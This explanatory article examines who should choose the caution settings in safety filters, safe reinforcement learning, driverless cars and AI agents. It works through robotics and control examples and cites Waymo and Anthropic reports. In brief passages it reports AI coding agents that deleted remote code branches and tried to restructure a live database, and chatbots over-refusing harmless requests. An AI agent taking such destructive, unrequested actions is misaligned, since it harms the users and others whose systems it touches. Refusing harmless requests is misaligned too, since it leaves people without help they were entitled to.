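# Who should set the conservatism parameter in safety-constrained controllers and AI agents

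## What a conservatism parameter decides

A conservatism parameter, written here as λ (lambda), is a number that makes an automated system more cautious, and usually less productive, as it rises. Delivery robots, self-driving cars, chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, and AI agents that run commands on a computer have such parameters. An engineer at the company that built the system, a manager at the company that uses it, or the user may choose the value, and the choice often affects people who had no part in it.

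### A delivery robot among pedestrians

Take a robot that carries meals across a busy square. Its planner, the program that works out where to drive next, predicts where nearby pedestrians will be over the next few seconds and gives every possible path a cost. The robot starts along the cheapest path, and then the planner runs again. At each moment along a path, the cost is

distance to the goal + λ × closeness to people

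where closeness is minus the distance to the nearest predicted pedestrian. λ works as an exchange rate. At λ = 0.5, a path that keeps the robot two metres farther from people can cost it one metre of progress and still come out even.

At λ = 0 the second term vanishes, and the robot heads for the goal as if the square were empty. At a moderate value it bends its path around people and arrives later. At very high values it stops altogether, because in a crowd somebody is nearly always in the way. If a pedestrian stands directly between the robot and the goal, moving one metre forward brings the robot one metre nearer to both, so the cost changes by λ − 1. When λ is above 1, moving forward raises the cost and backing away lowers it.

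Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, ran this planner in simulation against pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. With λ = 0 the robot reached its goal in 8.6 seconds but passed within 16 centimetres of a pedestrian, which counted as a collision. With λ fixed at a high value it kept at least 2.2 metres from everyone and never arrived. A further version adjusted λ as it drove, raising it when people came near. That robot arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, provided the adjustment was quick enough; with the slowest adjustment it took 20 seconds and did collide. The test used a single scene, and the recorded pedestrians could not step aside for the robot, so the times do not carry over to a real pavement. (The paper's general theory gives λ the opposite sign, with large values for bold decisions. The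 robot experiment uses the sign adopted here.)

Roboticists call the stalled case the freezing robot problem. According to *L2B* (2020), a paper on crowd navigation, once congestion passes a certain level, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Researchers are still working on the problem. According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense simulated crowds omit the crowd's density, so it is unclear whether a robot that copes in one of these crowds would cope in a denser one.

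### Controllers, agents and safety filters

A controller is a program that reads sensors and sends commands to motors many times a second. In a learned controller, engineers fit some or all of this program to data instead of writing it by hand. The delivery robot might learn only how to predict pedestrians' movements, or it might learn the whole process of turning camera images into steering commands.

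An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as searching the web or editing files. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log in which agents overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, and another tried to restructure a live database.

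A constraint is a condition that the system must not break. The robot's closeness penalty is weaker, because a large enough gain in progress can outweigh it. No gain can outweigh the constraint "never touch a wall". Keeping a constraint requires looking ahead, however. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall half a metre away, it hasn't broken the constraint yet, but it can no longer brake in time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore distinguish the constraint set, which holds every state the designer permits, from a safe set, which holds only permitted states from which the right commands can keep the system within the constraint set indefinitely.

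Engineers can build constraints into the planner or leave them to a safety filter, a component that checks a controller's proposed action and changes it if it would break a safety condition. The filter works independently of the controller, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out, so engineers can use it with a learned controller that nobody has fully analysed. Wang and colleagues describe a filter as having a monitor that tests whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system inside the safe set, and a rule for when to intervene. This rule affects how the machine behaves around people. Some filters do nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the fallback. This leaves the controller the most freedom but can produce erratic motion when the controller keeps driving the system towards the edge. Filters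 built on barrier functions instead compute the permitted action closest to the proposed one at every step, which makes the motion smoother.

A fallback action is what a system does when its preferred action is judged too risky, such as a robot stopping or an AI agent asking its user. It is assumed to be safe, but that assumption can be wrong. One of the rival planners that Lekeufack and colleagues tested sometimes found no acceptable path and left the robot standing still, and pedestrians ran into it. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd-navigation system designed to address this problem. When the main plan fails its safety check, the software tests a small library of alternatives, such as holding position, slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes, and if braking also fails the check, the software logs a moment with no certified action.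 Each such moment weakens the paper's guarantee on how often the robot comes too close to people.

### Four kinds of setting

Few real systems have a parameter labeled λ. Control engineers often set the decay rate k of a control barrier function, a function of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. k limits how fast that function may decrease, so a larger k allows a faster approach to danger, the opposite of the effect of a larger λ. Engineers who train a controller using rewards choose either a penalty weight w, the reward deducted per unit of safety cost, or a cost limit d, the maximum average safety cost allowed. Chatbots and the filters around them have a refusal threshold, the estimated probability of harm (or classifier score) above which they decline or block a request, so a lower threshold means more caution. Agents have a permission mode, which determines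 which of their actions need a person's approval and is chosen from a short list of options rather than set as a number.

### Three questions in one number

Someone who types λ = 0.5 into a settings file answers a factual question, a value question and a question of authority, though it looks like a single technical act.

The factual question is what rate of harm each setting produces. Experiments can answer much of it, as the delivery robot's times and distances show, but someone must first decide what counts as harm. The results table in *Conformal Decision Theory* lists a run with a closest distance of 80 centimetres as a collision, presumably because the distance is measured between the centres of bodies. The table doesn't record whether pedestrians had to stop short or were frightened. A city official who counted those events would get a different rate of harm from the same runs.

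The value question is how much harm is acceptable for the benefit. The robot with the adjusted λ took about twice as long as the boldest one. No measurement can show whether an extra metre of clearance is worth eight more seconds per crossing, since that depends on how much a late meal matters compared with a bruised shin. The researchers had to take a position on this to run their test. They set a target distance from people of two metres, averaged over the trip, so the robot could pass somebody at 1.1 metres and still meet it.

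People who think they are answering only the factual question often answer the value question as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) reports a long-standing criticism that risk assessments contain hidden values that make people too ready to accept risk. To show how values enter these assessments, it gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying the flight when the engine is sound is a mistake, but flying with a broken engine is far worse, so it makes sense to ground the plane on evidence too weak to establish a scientific finding. Deciding what to do calls for a different standard of proof than deciding what is true. An engineer who waits for statistically significant evidence of danger before raising λ is applying the scientific standard to a practical decision, and is therefore also taking a view about which mistake is worse.

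The authority question is who may answer the value question and change the setting. In *Risk*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophy of risk, Shrader-Frechette (1998) asks who should define risk, who should evaluate it and by which rules, and when it is ethically acceptable to impose it on society. Her questions cover more than the final choice of a number, because whoever defines risk also decides whether the frightened pedestrian appears in the table. Good data do not supply authority either, so a robot company that knows its injury rate precisely may still have no standing to accept that rate on behalf of the people in the square.

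When people disagree about a setting, it is useful to establish whether they disagree about the injury rate or about whether that rate is too high, because more testing may help resolve the first disagreement but won't resolve the second.

### Who gains and who is exposed

Who sets the conservatism parameter matters more when the gains and harms fall on different people. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes classifying everyone concerned as risk-exposed, beneficiary or decision-maker, and then looking for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. A programmer who runs an agent on his own files holds all three roles, so how cautious the agent should be is largely up to him.

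With the delivery robot, these roles fall to different people. The operator chooses λ and earns more from faster crossings, and the customer gets a hot meal. A pedestrian bears the risk of a collision without benefiting from the delivery or agreeing to the risk, which is typical of what Shrader-Frechette calls societal risks. An operator that lowers λ therefore keeps the gain and passes most of the harm to strangers. Lawsuits and bad publicity shift some of the loss back to the company, but only for harms that someone notices and traces to it.

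Something like this has happened on public roads. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the Alphabet-owned driverless-taxi company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He calls the change necessary for the company to scale up in San Francisco. The article also describes a pedestrian, Schreiber, who had just cleared the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. He guessed that somebody had made the programming more aggressive, and he was right. His experience isn't evidence that injuries rose, but it shows that Waymo had made a value judgement on his behalf without his knowledge.

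When a user lets an AI agent work without approval on a shared system, colleagues and customers whose data is stored there bear part of the risk of that choice. Anthropic accounts for this in Claude Code's default rules, which block some actions that affect others, such as modifying a job the agent did not create.

### Harm from too much caution

Raising λ does not always protect the people exposed. Ludwick argues that cars which are too passive become disruptive. For example, a power cut in December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major routes. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and so many cars requested checks at the same time that slow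 responses added to the congestion. The company had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Blocked roads can lead to deaths. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that driverless cars have blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Cars have also driven straight into emergency scenes, so excess caution is at most part of the explanation. The stakes are lower on sidewalks. When several delivery robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk in 2026, their operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). No caution setting was at fault, but a cluster of robots that froze because of one would obstruct a sidewalk in the same way.

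Chatbots do this kind of harm less visibly, by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Refusing to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix does not make the parent any safer.

Caution can also lead users to remove the protection themselves. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concerned routine commands, but it also suspects that many users were approving them by reflex. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. That figure combines users who turned off all the prompts with users who turned off only some, and Anthropic published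 it to support a change of default. A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in the mode that bypasses permissions, where a stricter rule about when to ask would not have protected anyone.

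## Setting the decay rate of a barrier function

For a car approaching a parked lorry, the control barrier function h can simply be the distance between them in metres. The safe set is every state with h ≥ 0, and a safety filter built on h enforces one condition at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and k, the decay rate, is a positive constant that somebody has to choose. If k is 0.2, h can fall by at most 10 units a second when h is 50, by at most 1 unit a second when h is 5, and not at all when h is 0. The machine therefore slows down as it nears the boundary and never crosses it. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2025) expresses this as a lower bound on h, which after t seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−kt). A larger k makes this bound fall faster.

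### How the filter picks an action

Many times a second, the filter reads the machine's state and computes h. It then uses a model of the machine to predict how fast h would change under each possible command, and rules out any command that would make h fall faster than k·h. If the controller's proposed command is allowed, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the allowed command closest to the proposed one, measured by squared distance.

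Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall, k is 0.5, and the controller proposes moving at 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second sideways. The filter allows at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 metres per second towards the wall. It therefore picks the closest permitted command, which is 2 metres per second towards the wall and still 1 metre per second sideways.

This search is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) ran such a filter on a simulated robot arm with 168 safety conditions, and it still produced more than 1,000 commands a second.

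### A car approaching an obstacle

Let D be the car's distance from the obstacle, and let h = D. Driving at speed v shrinks D by v metres every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ kD. If the driver (or the driving software) goes as fast as the filter permits, then v = kD, and the car has to slow down as D falls. The required deceleration is k times the speed, or k²D.

| k | Speed limit at 50 m | Braking needed at 50 m | Time to get from 50 m to 1 m |
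|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 20 s |
| 0.4 | 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 10 s |
| 0.5 | 25 m/s | 12.5 m/s² | 8 s |

The last row requires harder braking than an ordinary car's brakes and tyres can provide. If the brakes were strong enough for every row and the model of the car were perfect, all three cars would stop short of the obstacle. Every value of k would then be equally safe, and the choice would affect only how long the trip takes and how hard the passengers are thrown forward.

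So k is not a probability of harm. Doubling k does not double the chance of a crash, and no value of k corresponds to "one collision in a million kilometres". k affects safety only when the assumptions fail, and the size of the effect depends on which assumption fails and by how much.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Weak brakes are the simplest case. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can follow the k = 0.4 limit from 50 metres but not the k = 0.5 limit. At k = 0.5 it would be doing 25 m/s at 50 metres and would need 39 metres to stop. It could still stop with 11 metres to spare if the filter braked as hard as it could, but the safety guarantee would no longer hold. At k = 0.6 it would be doing 30 m/s at 50 metres, would need 56 metres to stop, and would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even under full braking.

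Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes respond half a second late, a car that reaches its limit 50 metres from the obstacle keeps its speed for that half second and ends up 1 m/s over the limit with k = 0.2, or 4 m/s over with k = 0.4. The effect of a sensor error is proportional to k. If the sensors overstate the distance by one metre, a car travelling at the limit hits the obstacle at 0.2 m/s with k = 0.2 and at 0.4 m/s with k = 0.4.

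A larger k always permits a faster approach, but it can lead to a better outcome when the model is wrong. Imagine a robot that must keep three metres from people, so that h is the distance minus three. A person walks towards it at 0.5 m/s, but the filter's model assumes that people stand still. Once the person is inside the three metres, h is negative, and the condition forces the robot to back away, faster for a larger k. The gap stops shrinking when the robot reverses at the person's speed. With k = 0.2 that leaves half a metre between them, and with k = 0.4 it leaves 1.75 metres. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) prove a general bound of this kind on how far a disturbance can push the system past the boundary, and the bound shrinks as k grows.

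### How engineers choose k

One common method is to raise k until the hardware nears its limits. Morton and Pavone advise designers to tune the arm's ordinary controller for good performance without constraints, then add the constraints and raise the decay constants from 1 until the joints come close to their speed or torque limits during fast motions. A value of 10 worked well throughout their experiments. For the car, with a top speed of 20 m/s and brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², the method gives k = 0.4. On a wet road that halves the braking, the same car could achieve only k = 0.2.

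This is a sensible way to find the largest k that the machine can achieve, but it settles the value question by default, because it sets k from the motors' limits and ignores the injury that a bystander would suffer if the model were wrong. Morton and Pavone note that adding speed or torque limits to the filter can void the proof of safety, though the filter often still works. When no command satisfies every constraint, their software lets the arm violate some at a high penalty. They had not yet tested the system on a physical arm.

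Another approach starts from the disturbances the machine may meet, such as gusts of wind. *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) tightens the barrier condition by an allowance of s²/(4c) + c·B², where B is the largest disturbance expected, s is the most that a unit of disturbance can change h per second, and c is a gain that the designer picks. The allowance is smallest at c = s/(2B), where it equals s·B, just enough to cover the fastest that the disturbance could reduce h. Any other c makes the controller more cautious than the worst case requires, which reduces performance.

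Wang, Xiao and Zhang tested this on a simulated cruise control. A car that wanted to travel at 35 m/s came up behind one doing 20 m/s and had to stay at least 10 metres back, while random disturbances acted on its speed and acceleration. The standard barrier let the gap fall below 10 metres, and the version with the allowance did not. They derived only c from the physics, and set the two decay rates to 5 and 10 without deriving them. Somebody also has to supply B, and a designer who has seen only mild disturbances will choose too small a number. Their second version needs no B, because its allowance grows without limit as the car nears the boundary, but it has further gains to choose.

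The same division appears in more recent work on flying robots. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, built a filter for a 38-gram quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind. In their simulations, they left both decay constants at 3 and varied the caution using an estimate of the model's error, which the software updates during flight (a form of online calibration, covered in a later section). They also chose the minimum probability, 60%, that this estimate would cover the true error.

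### Two constants instead of one

The car example assumed that the filter commands speed directly. A real accelerator or brake pedal changes acceleration, which takes time to change the car's speed and longer to change its distance. Engineers therefore apply the barrier condition twice. They define an intermediate quantity, dh/dt + k₁·h, and require that it also stays positive and shrinks no faster than a second constant, k₂, allows. This gives them two decay rates to set, and machines with more steps between command and position need more.

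When there are several constants, engineers often resort to a grid search, trying many combinations in simulation and keeping one that performs well. Xu and Alrifaee used a dense grid to test the standard advice that a larger constant makes the filter less conservative. Their simulated robot started at 10 m/s and had two seconds to get past a round obstacle. They varied k₁ from 2.1 to 10 and k₂ from 0.5 to 10, and treated a higher average forward speed as less conservative.

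The advice failed for many of the pairs. When k₂ was below 5.3, raising k₁ made the robot slower. Changing k₂ made no difference when k₁ was 3 or less, but at higher values of k₁, a larger k₂ made the robot faster. The most cautious pair on the grid had the largest k₁ and the smallest k₂. Some settings were so restrictive that the robot did not get past the obstacle in time.

When k₂ is small, a smaller k₁ allows a faster approach. A larger k₁ makes the intermediate quantity start higher, and the small k₂ keeps it from falling quickly, so h has to stay large. In the experiment, h started at about 96. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0.5, Xu and Alrifaee's formula gives a lower bound on h of about 48 after one second. Lowering k₁ to 3 reduces that bound to about 24.

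The choice of k₁ also depends on the situation in which the filter takes over. It must be at least the initial rate of approach divided by h, which gave the lower limit of 2.1. A pair of constants that suits a slow start may therefore be inadmissible for a fast one. Xu and Alrifaee propose a different formulation with a single constant, and in their test a larger value did always make the robot faster. The simulated robot could accelerate at up to 1,000 m/s², about a hundred times gravity, so the experiment isolates the effect of the constants and does not test weak actuators.

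A reviewer cannot tell from a change log entry such as "k₁ raised from 3 to 10" whether the machine became more or less conservative. The reviewer needs to see both constants and a test of the resulting behaviour.

### Barriers learned from data

Engineers may be unable to write down h for a complicated machine, or for one that uses a camera to sense its surroundings. They can instead train a neural network to serve as h, using recordings of safe and unsafe runs. The filter then works as before, but the mathematical guarantee is lost because the network may violate the barrier condition in some states.

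Whether those faults do any harm depends on the controller behind the filter, because its proposals determine which states the machine visits and which commands the filter has to check. Controllers may differ in how often they bring the machine to states where the network is wrong, and some may never do so. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, tested this by pairing the same learned barriers with different controllers. In one task, a simulated agent had to reach a goal using overhead images, and they measured the share of 50 runs that included a collision.

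| Controller | No filter | Ordinary learned barrier | Barrier trained to distrust unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | not reported | 20% | 4% |
| Imitates all recorded runs | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| Imitates only the safe runs | 22% | 16% | 0% |

With the ordinary barrier, the collision rate varied from 6% to 20% depending on the controller. The controller that had imitated only safe runs did better than its less cautious counterpart without a filter but worse with one, so a controller's performance without a filter is a poor predictor of its performance with a learned barrier. In an easier version of the task, where the agent knew its exact position, both barriers prevented every collision with all three controllers.

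A learned filter can increase safety violations. In a simulated swimming task, one controller trained by imitation exceeded the speed limit more than twice as often with the ordinary barrier as without it, although the results varied widely between training runs. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filter may have steered the swimmer into states unlike those in the recordings.

The training objective contains the decay rate k, so an engineer who changes k after training is using a network that learned to satisfy a different condition. Replacing the controller, which a developer may regard as a routine software update, can also change the collision rate, even if k and the barrier stay the same. Test results for a value of k therefore may not apply to another controller, and approval of that value should name the controller used in the tests.

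### Letting an operator tune the barrier

All the methods so far leave the choice with an engineer, but Cosner and colleagues tried asking the person watching the robot. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles to a goal using its cameras. Its filter had four settings: the decay rate k, one gain that guards against errors in following commands, and two that guard against errors in locating obstacles.

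The researchers could set the last two gains theoretically, using worst-case estimates of the errors. In simulation, a robot with those values stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal, so they looked for better values using an operator's reactions.

In each round the robot made three runs, each with a different combination of settings. The operator said which run in each pair was better and labelled each run "safe" or "unsafe". An algorithm used these answers to estimate how much the operator would like the other combinations, then chose three new ones to try. It favoured combinations that might be the best, and it searched along a random line through the best one so far because examining every combination each time would have taken too long.

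The safety labels steered the search away from combinations that the operator would probably call unsafe, but did not rule them out. In this study "unsafe" meant undesirable, not catastrophic, and the researchers argued that stricter methods would have rejected many good settings. They also put safety and performance on one scale. The algorithm assumes that the operator has a single hidden score for each combination and calls a run unsafe when its score falls below a threshold. It therefore distinguishes a frightening run from a tediously slow one only by how low each scores.

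The operator completed 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 runs out of 13,310 possible combinations. The simulation shifted the obstacles' perceived positions ten centimetres from their true ones to mimic faulty perception. The laboratory and outdoor stages each ended when the operator was satisfied.

By the end of the simulation, the robot passed between the obstacles with the preferred setting, and the search had produced what the researchers call "only minor safety violations". The preferred decay rate was 3 after the simulation, 4 after the laboratory runs and 5 after the outdoor runs, while the gain against command-following errors fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The robot completed the course with the final settings, and the researchers also tried them on other arrangements of obstacles. They do not report a rate of collisions or near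 misses for these settings or compare the choices of different operators.

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers on a software toolbox for this kind of tuning, describes the result more generously. It says that the method finds settings people prefer "while still preserving safety guarantees". In the original study, the researchers said they had relaxed the robust safety requirements, which fits the numbers better. For one of the gains that protect against location errors, the worst-case calculation called for a value of about 0.485, and the operator finally chose 0.02. That value keeps some protection but not the full guarantee.

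### What the operator's choice can settle

The operator in this study had real influence over the trade-off between speed and clearance. Comparing runs is a reasonable way to express a view about that trade-off, because most people can say which of two walks they prefer even though few can say whether k should be 3 or 4. Tucker and colleagues cite evidence that such comparisons are more reliable than numerical ratings, and they treat category labels as the noisiest kind of answer in their toolbox. This is awkward because the safety judgement in this study was given as a category label.

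The researchers had made the larger decisions before the first run. They capped k at 5, and the operator ended up at that limit but might have gone higher if the range had allowed it. They capped the gain at 0.05, although theory put it at 0.485, so the operator could not have chosen the fully guaranteed setting. The researchers also chose how readily the search should avoid doubtful combinations, which is itself a conservatism parameter.

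An operator's satisfaction can't answer the factual question either. Someone who has watched 120 runs knows what the robot usually does, but will almost certainly not have seen a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs (a later section covers statistical bounds on failure). The drift towards bolder settings could equally mean that the operator had learned how capable the robot was or that nothing bad had happened yet, and the study provides no way to tell which.

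This mattered little in the experiment, because the obstacles were objects and the robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the obstacles had been people, the operator would have been choosing how close the robot may come to them. The procedure doesn't give the operator the right to make that choice. But the algorithm doesn't require the operator to be the one comparing the runs, so a developer could ask the pedestrians to compare the same pairs.

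In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) instead let the operator override the barrier filter. The operator flies a drone by hand with a force-feedback control device. The filter computes a command that meets its safety constraint but never sends it to the drone. The device turns the difference between that command and the operator's into a force on the operator's hand. The operator feels a push away from the obstacle and can overpower it.

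To personalise the pushes, the operator first flies with standard settings, then replays the recording from the drone's camera view. At a few moments the operator changes the force to what it should have been, perhaps an earlier and stronger push near pedestrians and a gentler one near walls. Software fills in the moments between these corrections and adjusts two gains until the filter's forces match the corrected ones as closely as possible. One gain multiplies the clearance, and raising it makes the filter less conservative. The other multiplies the speed of approach, and raising it makes the filter more conservative. Even a specialist would find it hard to predict how a given pair of gains will feel, which is a good reason to let people demonstrate what they want.

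In the quadruped study, the operator's preferences changed a limit that the robot then enforced. Here they change only a warning, and the operator has full control of the drone throughout. Personalising a warning therefore needs less justification than loosening a limit, but it can still harm others, because an operator who finds the pushes annoying can turn them down and may then notice a pedestrian too late. Zhang and Tron report that their method reduces the mismatch between the forces and the operator's demonstrated preferences, which shows that the device behaves more as its user wishes but not that the drone flies more safely.

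The design includes a way to protect other people. It sorts obstacles into groups with separate gains, and it can learn the gains for some groups while leaving the rest at their standard values. A developer could let operators personalise the response to walls and trees but keep the response to pedestrians fixed.

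## Setting a penalty weight or a cost limit

A barrier filter corrects a controller's actions one at a time. Engineers can also build caution into the controller while they train it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which counts something bad, such as collisions. The usual aim is to

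maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Lowering d makes the system more cautious, so d runs opposite to λ.

There are two practical ways to train such a policy. In the first, a person fixes a penalty weight w, and training maximises

expected reward − w × expected cost

Here, raising w increases caution, as raising λ does. In the second approach, a person sets the cost limit d, and the training algorithm searches for the weight that brings the cost down to d. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier.

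### A fast policy and a slow one

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies, and its safety cost is the number of near misses with pedestrians per day. The fast policy earns a reward of 100 and has a safety cost of 5, while the slow one earns 80 and has a safety cost of 1. With a penalty weight of w, the fast policy scores 100 − 5w and the slow one scores 80 − w. The scores are equal at w = 5, so training picks the fast policy if w is lower and the slow one if w is higher.

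Now suppose a colleague multiplies every reward by ten. The policies earn 1,000 and 800, and the choice between them flips at w = 50. A weight of 20, which used to select the slow policy, now selects the fast one, although neither the weight nor the streets have changed.

With a cost limit of d = 3, using the fast policy every day would exceed the limit, and using the slow one every day would leave part of it unused. The best option is to use each policy on half of the days, which earns an average reward of 90 at an average cost of 3. If d rose to 4, the robot could use the fast policy on three days in four and earn 95. Allowing one more near miss per day therefore adds 5 points of reward, which matches the penalty weight at which the choice between the two policies flips. Multiplying the rewards by 10 would raise this figure to 50 but leave the mixture unchanged.

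Outsiders can debate a limit stated in units of harm. A city council can ask whether three near misses a day is too many, or how many a human courier causes. It can't judge a penalty weight of w = 5 without knowing what a point of reward is worth. If a point is worth one euro, a near miss is priced at five euros, and the council may have strong views about that. The implied price is therefore worth asking for even when the setting is a limit.

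However, the limit applies to an average. Half of the days in the mixture have five near misses, and the quiet days don't make those days any safer for pedestrians.

### How training finds the weight

After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the weight. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual rule:

new w = max(0, old w + step size × (measured cost − d))

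The weight rises while the policy is over the limit, falls while it is under, and never goes below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". If no policy can meet the limit, the weight keeps rising.

In the delivery robot example, training can alternate between the fast and slow policies forever. Suppose the step size is 0.5, w starts at 0.5, and each round picks the best policy for the current weight. The fast policy is 2 over the limit, so w rises by 1 each round until it reaches 5.5. Training then switches to the slow policy, which is 2 under the limit, so w drops to 4.5 and training switches back to the fast policy. The average cost over the rounds is 3, which meets the limit, but an engineer who stops training and ships the latest policy gets a robot that has either five near misses a day or one.

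Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate for a similar reason. The weight responds late, so it is too small while the policy becomes dangerous and too large once the policy has recovered. One remedy in the textbook is to let the weight respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated past excess. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit and is stronger where changes to the policy have less effect on cost.

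Belouadah and colleagues tested their method on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its final average cost was under the limit on all nine. On one task, in which a simulated car presses buttons while avoiding obstacles, four established methods ended with costs of about 33 to 35 under the same limit. Setting d = 25 therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller will stay under 25, and whoever approves the limit also needs to see the measured cost. Some settings still have to be chosen when the penalty weight is learned. Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of their correction to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks, though they also propose a formula that sets it automatically.

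### Penalising only the excess

A fixed weight can also enforce a limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) multiplies the weight by the square of how far the policy's cost exceeds the limit. Costs below the limit carry no penalty, so a very high weight does not freeze the robot. In the delivery example, the best mixture would exceed the limit of 3 near misses by 2.5/w, which is 0.1 at w = 25 and 0.01 at w = 250. The weight now controls how strictly training enforces the limit, and the limit d controls how cautious the robot is.

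Wolf and colleagues trained a program to explore a small grid world as widely as possible under a safety constraint, using penalty weights from 0.005 to 100. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it further hardly changed how widely the program explored. Training took longer, though, at about 10,000 rounds for the highest weight compared with 2,200 for the lowest. Among policies saved late in training, 92% of those trained with a fixed weight were within 0.01 of meeting the constraint, compared with 51% for a method that learns its multiplier.

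Belouadah and colleagues are less favourable to penalty methods, arguing that the weights need careful tuning and that large ones can magnify errors in the training signal. This is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' position, because Wolf and colleagues' theory also requires more data as the weight rises, and they tested it on only a few fairly simple tasks.

With either form of penalty, the weight a system needs depends on the scale of the cost as well as the scale of the reward. If engineers start recording intrusions into a pedestrian's space in decimetres instead of metres, every cost becomes ten times larger. To keep the same behaviour, they must divide an ordinary weight by 10 and a weight on the squared excess by 100.

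In practice, researchers often find a fixed weight by trying several. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. The highest value allowed was the largest that kept the average reward above 75% of what the program earned with no penalty. Among the allowed values that did not clearly reduce the reward, the researchers took the one with the fewest violations. In a driving task called CarGoal, no value kept enough of the reward, so they used 0.3, which came closest. (They also tested a weight that adjusts itself during deployment, which a later section covers.)

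This rule is easy to reproduce, but it puts performance first. It selects as much caution as possible with almost no loss of performance, and if every penalty in the sweep causes a larger loss, it selects the smallest one. That may suit a comparison of algorithms, but a company that used the rule for a street robot would be deciding in its own favour how much performance to give up for safety.

### A limit that suits one task and not another

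A cost limit is easier to interpret than a weight, which may lead designers to set one limit for every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tests this on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots for testing safe learning. Cost is the number of time steps spent above a speed limit in the three running tasks and the number of collisions in the three navigation tasks. The table gives the average reward of a standard algorithm that learns its multiplier, first with a limit chosen for each task and then with a limit of 20 for all.

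| Task | Limit chosen for the task | Reward at that limit | Reward at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal (reach a target) | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push (move a box to a target) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button (press the right button) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

The uniform limit is tighter than the original on Push and Button, where it cut the reward by 62% and 71%. Li and colleagues describe these returns as falling "to near zero", which slightly overstates the drop for this algorithm. On the running tasks the uniform limit is looser, and the robots used almost all of the extra allowance. Their costs rose from about 5 to about 20, but their reward rose by at most 7%, so training will use the cost a limit allows even when it gains little reward.

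The fall on Button may be partly due to how the robots were trained. Belouadah and colleagues ran the same kind of algorithm on a button task from the same collection with a limit of 25. It earned 9.05, about as much as Li and colleagues' version earned with a limit of 40. The two groups used different software, and their versions of the task may differ in difficulty.

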